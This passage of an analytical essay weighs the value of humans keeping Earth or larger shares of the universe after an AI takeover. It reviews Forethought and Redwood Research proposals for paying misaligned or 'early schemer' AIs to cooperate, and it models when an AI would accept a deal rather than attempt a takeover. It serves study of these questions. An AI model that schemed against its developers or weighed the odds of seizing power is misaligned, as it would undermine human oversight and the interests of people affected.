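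Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that general agreement is unlikely and that trade is more promising, though threats could make the outcome worse than extinction. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future below 1% of its potential. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of these arguments, then lowered it to 5–10% after studying them more closely. These estimates are judgements rather than calculations, and they depend heavily on how one weighs different moral theories.

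### Earth's share of a likelier future

On a linear theory, choosing a more realistic baseline barely helps Earth. The table assumes that people use Earth perfectly.

| Human-run future | Its value | Earth's share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 5 × 10^-30 |
| MacAskill's higher estimate | 0.1 | 5 × 10^-29 |
| MacAskill's lower estimate | 0.05 | 10^-28 |
| Average of the five-factor model, before rescaling | 0.03 | 2 × 10^-28 |
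| Ordinary happy lives everywhere, if Dostoevsky was right about bliss | 2 × 10^-8 | 3 × 10^-22 |

Even these small increases may be overestimates. People who would have wasted 95% of the galaxies' potential might waste 95% of Earth's too. Earth would then have 5 × 10^-30 of the value in every row, because the two inefficiencies cancel. Its share would be larger only if being confined to Earth somehow made people wiser, perhaps because they would have a billion years to think and nothing to conquer.

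On a bounded theory, we need to compare Earth's 0.8 with the value of a human-run universe on the same theory. We can't divide it by MacAskill's 0.05 and conclude that Earth is 16 times as good as the expected human future, because his estimate reflects uncertainty between theories, while 0.8 applies only if value levels off at about the scale of a planet.

If that universe contained nothing bad, it could be close to the ceiling even if people used it wastefully, because vast resources make up for poor use. Earth has no such margin. With the earlier exponential formula and k equal to a third of an Earth, the values are:

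| How well people use resources | Earth | All the galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0.95 | 1 |
| A tenth as well | 0.26 | 1 |
| A hundredth as well | 0.03 | 1 |

If we count good and bad separately, misery in a few star systems could cancel all the good in the universe, while a well-run Earth would still be worth about 0.9. Custody might then be far better than the future humans would have made. When the value of a human-run universe is close to zero or negative, a share of it is not meaningful, so we should subtract one future's value from the other's instead.

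### A human-run universe against an AI-run one

The choice of baseline matters much more outside Earth. On a linear theory, a takeover that leaves humans on Earth loses about h − a, where a is the AI's value efficiency. Earth's contribution is too small to show up in this table.

| Human-run universe (h) | AI-run universe (a) | Loss from takeover | Custody as a share of the human-run future |
|---|---|---|---|
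| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 200% |

An AI that achieves 1% of the value of the best feasible future loses nearly everything that was possible, but it still achieves a fifth of what people would probably have managed. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that calling an AI takeover bad for the long run means judging that AIs would run civilisation worse than humans would. He expects most readers to agree. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, also expects that AIs would probably use the galaxies much worse than humans would.

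How much worse an AI takeover would make the future depends partly on which minds would come to agree about what is good. A takeover does the most damage if humans would converge with one another but AIs would not. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this common view less plausible than two alternatives, because shared human nature seems too weak to guide everyone to the best future if that future is a very narrow target. One alternative is that something about the right view attracts many kinds of minds, perhaps including AIs, in which case an AI-run universe might be good. The other is that hardly anyone converges at all, and then a human-run universe would also be nearly worthless by most people's standards.

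This narrows the gap less than it might seem. Convergence requires good conditions for reflection, and an AI that has seized power may not want to reflect. Even without convergence, h could be a hundred times a when both are tiny.

A human-run universe might also be run by a small group that seized power. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that AIs may have better values in expectation than an average human, but that we are much less sure what those values will be. Since a takeover is more likely when values are bad, this extra uncertainty could make the AIs that seize power worse than the humans who do.

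For example, suppose human values average 0 on some scale with a standard deviation of 1, AI values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and both are normally distributed. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, the humans who seize it average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.2.

People also disagree about whether a great future has to remain human. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes "humanity forever" views, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about even if the successors reflected carefully and did nothing cruel. On an opposing view, a great future must differ radically from humanity today, in its values and perhaps in who lives there, so a human-run universe that preserved present values would be a failure.

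### Whether preventing a takeover only delays it

All these comparisons assume that humans would keep the galaxies if no AI took them now. Barnett rejected this assumption in February 2026, in a reply to David Denkenberger in the comments on his case for accelerating AI. Denkenberger had argued that even a tiny difference in value between a human-run and an AI-run universe would add up to an enormous amount. Barnett thinks preventing a takeover would probably just delay the loss of human control. Humans would then gain only some extra time in charge of Earth, a very short period by astronomical standards.

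If Barnett is right, the interests of people now alive matter much more in deciding how fast to develop AI. He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point, because he thinks the longer delay would lead to the deaths of nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved.

Denkenberger replied that humans will probably, but not certainly, lose control eventually. Even if the probability of losing it were 99.9999999%, humans would have a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping it. With h at 0.05 and a at 0.01, that chance is worth 4 × 10^-11 of the best feasible future, or 8 × 10^18 times as much as a perfectly used Earth.

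Whether even a one-in-a-billion chance is realistic depends on how the risk of losing control changes over time. If humans had a constant 1% chance of losing control each century, they would keep it for 10,000 years on average, and their chance of keeping it for a billion years would be less than one in 10^43,000. If the risk started at 1% and halved every century, they would have about a 98% chance of keeping control forever.

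MacAskill gives reasons why the risk could fall. AIs loyal to a constitution could enforce it indefinitely, people could live much longer or choose their successors' values, and there may eventually be no new inventions left to upset the balance of power. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but eventually settles into a slot. The same technologies could also keep a bad government in power. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that such changes could last but says MacAskill hasn't shown that we can predict which ones would make the future better. For example, immortal rulers might entrench their mistakes or learn from them.

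Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Barnett's post, suggested that a takeover's effects on the future might almost disappear after a while. This seems less likely if star systems are easy to defend. Humans would then need to keep control only until they had launched the first wave of settlers, which could happen within decades. They would still have to stop the settlers' own AIs from taking over later.

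If value is proportional to resources, even a temporary delay in the AI's takeover could be worth more than keeping only Earth. Earth receives about as much sunlight in a billion years as the Sun gives off in six months. If people captured the Sun's whole output for a year and used it as well as they would have used Earth's sunlight, they would achieve about twice as much as in a billion years confined to Earth, even if they lost everything afterwards.

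## What a larger allotment would add

The Sun gives off two billion times as much power as Earth receives, so on a linear theory humans would gain enormously if the AI let them keep the whole solar system. The table extends the comparison to the Milky Way and to 1% of the affectable universe, about 200 million galaxies. Its figures hold only if people use every allotment perfectly and nothing the AI does matters morally. The bounded columns use the earlier exponential formula, in which k sets how soon value levels off.

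| Allotment | Linear | Bounded, k = a third of an Earth | Bounded, k = the Sun's output | Bounded, k = the Milky Way's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 5 × 10^-30 | 0.95 | 5 × 10^-10 | 5 × 10^-21 |
| Solar system | 10^-20 | 1 | 0.63 | 10^-11 |
| Milky Way | 10^-9 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1% of everything | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the linear theory, keeping the solar system instead of only Earth multiplies the share of value kept by 2 billion. Keeping the Milky Way multiplies it by another 100 billion, and keeping 1% of everything multiplies it by a further 10 million, though 99% of the value would still be lost.

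If value levels off at the scale of a planet, Earth provides 95% of it and the rest of the solar system adds the other 5%. With a larger k, value levels off at a larger scale, so humanity needs a larger allotment before it gains much. Beyond that scale, additional galaxies add almost nothing.

Suppose someone gives equal weight to the linear theory and the planet-sized ceiling, and lets value run from 0 to 1 on both. They would value Earth at 0.475, the solar system at 0.5 and 1% of everything at 0.505. That 1% contains 18 orders of magnitude more resources than the solar system but adds only 0.005 in value. This person would care a great deal about whether humans keep a safe Earth and whether they get a large percentage of the galaxies, but very little about whether they get one galaxy or a thousand.

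A larger allotment could also change what people could become. Nesov points out in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that signals take years to travel between stars, so a mind that avoids those delays must keep its matter around one star. If humanity kept the whole solar system, human minds could come much closer in size to the AI's. Further stars would mostly add more minds and more time.

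### Why the two sides can both do well

The earlier trade, in which one group took the Milky Way and utilitarians took the rest, works even better if the first group takes less. If people who gain nothing from resources beyond a low ceiling take only the solar system, they have all they want, and people who value resources linearly lose one part in 10^20. An equal split would halve what the linear group gets without benefiting the other group.

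For this reason, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* recommends giving easily satisfied moral views a small fraction of all resources. It also suggests that the timing of a bargain matters, because many people want a long and comfortable life first and more galaxies only after that. If they bargain while they are still poor, they will mostly want the comfortable life. Once they have it, they may want the remaining galaxies as much as anyone does, which would make them much harder to satisfy.

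In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom consider three policies for a similar case, with humans on one side and super-beneficiaries (minds that get far more wellbeing from each unit of resources) on the other. This report adds the utilitarian's score for giving everything to humans, assuming that super-beneficiaries are a thousand times as efficient as humans.

| Who gets the resources | Ordinary human view | Total utilitarian view |
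|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | 1 | 0.001 |
| Super-beneficiaries get everything | 0 | 1 |
| Humans get 0.01%, super-beneficiaries 99.99% | 0.9 or more | 0.9999 |

A coin flip between the two extremes would give each side an expected value of about 0.5, so both should prefer the split. An ordinary human should refuse the split only if humans had more than a 90% chance of getting everything.

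Shulman and Bostrom's 0.9 is a judgement about how much people would still want, based on how rich the split would make them. If today's population shared 0.01% of the affectable universe's power, each person would have the output of more than a million suns. Someone whose desires grow in proportion to resources would still score the split at 0.0001.

Shulman and Bostrom think the harder task is keeping the split in place once the new minds exist. Ordinary principles of fairness could undo it. Digital minds with voting rights could rewrite the property laws. If everyone received the same basic income, minds that copy themselves quickly would multiply until each payment was too small to keep a human alive.

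One solution they suggest is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and build successors that want the same. But it may be wrong to design someone to consent. People would probably object to parents who genetically engineered their children to accept a particular division of property.

Limits on copying digital minds seem easier to defend. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, humans would probably restrict how often anyone used it, so a similar limit on digital minds would not necessarily be discrimination.

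### Setting aside a galaxy

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had suggested a smaller human share. He imagined people telling an AI to do whatever is morally right, and the AI finding that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then turn the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would die, because human brains aren't the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

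Bostrom preferred to leave humans and animals a preserve, such as the Milky Way, and let the AI convert the rest into matter that produces pleasure. By Ord's count of galaxies, the preserve would reduce the possible pleasure by only one 20-billionth. Bostrom thought that someone could choose this and still give morality great weight.

Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts that setting aside the Milky Way as a preserve would be justified. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere seems irrelevant, just as a murderer can't excuse the crime by pointing out that seven billion other people are still alive. The preserve might hold 10^24 thriving beings where there could have been 10^45 even happier ones. If so, choosing the preserve would be far worse than every other immoral act in history.

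The objection is hard to answer on a linear theory, because it values each region separately. The objection also follows from the reasoning that made a happy Earth an enormous good despite its tiny share, since if 8 × 10^16 lives on Earth count in full, so do the lives that could not exist if humanity were confined to a preserve.

But fractions do matter when people with different values are seeking an agreement. A utilitarian who might otherwise get nothing has good reason to accept a deal that gives them all but one galaxy, even while regretting the loss of that galaxy. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and admits that the argument from fractions might persuade him in practice. He objects to Bostrom presenting the choice as a way of taking morality seriously.

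### When a misaligned AI gets the rest

In both of Bostrom's examples, whoever gets the other galaxies fills them with happy minds, but a misaligned AI might fill them with nothing of value. If it took 99.99% of the resources and left humans 0.01%, an ordinary human could still score the outcome at 0.9. A total utilitarian's score would fall from 0.9999 to 0.0000001, because only the human share would produce any value, and humans would produce a thousandth as much with it as super-beneficiaries could. Humans would still achieve 2 × 10^25 times as much as they would by using Earth alone in the same way. On a linear theory, the size of the allotment therefore matters more when the AI's own activities are worthless.

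After a takeover, people would have little to offer in return for a larger share. The AI wouldn't need their labour, and they couldn't threaten it. They would get more only if the AI had some regard for them, or some outside reason to be generous.

An AI with such a motive could give people the whole Milky Way, which has about a billionth of the affectable universe's power. Greenblatt thinks an AI would lose at most about that same fraction by preserving Earth's environment, so an AI willing to lose that much for Earth could also give people the galaxy by giving up about another billionth.

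The AI might have other reasons to refuse humanity a galaxy. Even the nearest large galaxies are millions of light years away, so an impatient AI would want the Milky Way most. People with a galaxy could also build a rival AI. If star systems are easy to defend, the first AI might no longer be able to decide whether humans survive, and that independence would be a large part of a galaxy's appeal to them.

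### Offers to an AI before it takes over

Until an AI takes over, people can shut it down or decline to use it. In several proposals from 2025 and 2026, humans therefore keep control and pay a misaligned AI to cooperate.

Whether this works depends on how the AI values resources. Let p be the chance, in the AI's estimation, that it could take over, and q the chance that humans would pay what they promise. Suppose it gets nothing if a takeover fails or if humans break their promise. An AI with linear values will then accept a share x of the universe only if

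*q × x > p*

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill give the example of an AI that wants paperclips and has a 50% chance of taking over. Even if it trusted humans completely, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it from trying. The AI probably wouldn't believe such an offer, and if it did receive that much, it might soon be able to seize the rest.

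*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) explains why such a bargain gains nothing if each side is united and has linear values. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of taking over and trusts humans completely. It would need just over 10% of the universe to accept the bargain, and humans would keep just under 90%, about what they could have expected without it.

Distrust makes the bargain worse. The *Notes* suggest that humans might have a 50% chance of honouring an offer of half the universe, and that the AI might halve this again because it can't easily check what people tell it. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of the universe to the AI, enough to prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. Humans with linear values would do better to risk the attempt, since they would expect 90% of the universe without the deal and only 50% if they kept their promise, but humans whose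 values have a low ceiling might gladly make the deal.

Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. In their main example, the AI's utility from wealth w, in dollars, is

*u = 1 − exp(−0.01w)*

This is the same curve as for bounded moral theories, with k equal to $100. The table shows the smallest offer that would satisfy each kind of AI.

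| Chance of takeover | Chance of payment | AI with linear values | Risk-averse AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 4% of the universe | $4 |
| 10% | 25% | 40% of the universe | $51 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% of the universe | $394 |
| 90% | 51% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

The $394 figure comes from Thornley and MacAskill, who calculate that it amounts to about 10 cents a day. If training produced an AI like this, humans could keep almost the whole universe. An AI ten thousand times less sensitive to risk would want about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a superintelligence.

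The bottom row shows the proposal's main weakness. An AI that is almost sure of winning won't accept a less certain payment, however risk-averse it is. Thornley and MacAskill hope to make deals with less powerful AIs first, and pay them to reveal their misalignment or help align their successors. Developers would also have to make an AI risk-averse after failing to give it the right goals. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is easier to instill than the right goals, because it is compatible with many goals and developers can readily check whether an AI chose the safer gamble.

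Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also concentrates on weaker AIs, specifically those that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI expects more capable AIs to replace it, and they may not share its goals. It could help them take over and hope they reward it, or it could help humans, who are already here to negotiate with it.

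Both sides can gain from a deal even if they have linear values. Suppose an early AI accepts 4% of the universe in return for help that reduces the chance of a later takeover from 30% to 10%. Humans' expected share then rises from 70% to about 86%. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that there may be little time for such a deal. If AI improves very fast, developers might go almost directly from models they can control without offering anything in return to models that would require more than developers can offer.

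### Making promises hold

A payment of any size is useless if the AI doesn't expect to receive it. AIs are not legal persons, so they can't own property or sue a company that breaks a promise. Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The developer would donate to it on the AI's behalf, and most of the money would stay invested until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, would go further and let AIs hold property and make contracts, as corporations do.

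Promises of galaxies are harder to believe than promises of money. The *Taxonomy* notes that people today have no authority to commit resources in the far future, and that later generations could take back what an AI had received. One remedy is to pay the AI soon and irreversibly, but nobody can hand over a galaxy soon. The deals that an AI has most reason to trust therefore do little to settle who gets the universe.

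Developers also routinely deceive AIs when testing them. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal for companies to attach a reliable "honest" tag to real offers and compensate AIs they have deceived. It also reports an early experiment in which researchers let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money changed Claude's behaviour no more than the chance to raise its objection with a member of Anthropic's staff did, so the experiment is weak evidence that payment would restrain an ambitious AI.

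An AI's promise to humans would be still harder to enforce. If an AI agreed to leave humans the Milky Way in return for help with its takeover, people would have to rely on its word after it no longer needed them. Neighbours in other galaxies couldn't do much to police the agreement either. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* gives the example of a trader who keeps a bargain for two million years while the other party cheats. It discusses putting superintelligent surveillance on the probes, which humans could insist on only while they still had some control over the launch.

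### Nesov on waiting

Nesov also thinks the size of humanity's share depends on the transition, when AIs are powerful but don't yet have an overwhelming advantage. This period could last for decades if the first human-level AIs delay building successors. Humans could still bargain with the AIs or fight them then, though the AIs would benefit in a conflict from their speed and ability to copy themselves. People might also gradually hand over control without any conflict.

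He would prefer that humanity delay building such AIs, and argues that most discussion of the right speed uses far too short a timescale. Waiting a thousand years would put roughly 3,000 galaxies out of reach, less than a millionth of the total. On a linear theory, the wait would be worthwhile if it raised humanity's chance of keeping the galaxies by even one in a million, as long as it didn't create a larger risk.

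Something else might destroy humanity during a thousand-year pause on advanced AI. Nesov replies that humans cause nearly all the serious risks over that period. A world that could stop everyone from building advanced AI for that long could probably also control engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but a government strong enough to enforce the pause might itself become a lasting tyranny.

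The wait would be much worse for people now alive, who would lose whatever medical advances AI could have brought them. Nesov answers that they could have their bodies frozen in the hope that later technology will revive them, and takes the small number who do so as a sign that few people care about living much longer. One commenter explained the low uptake more simply by pointing out that nobody has yet revived a frozen mouse.
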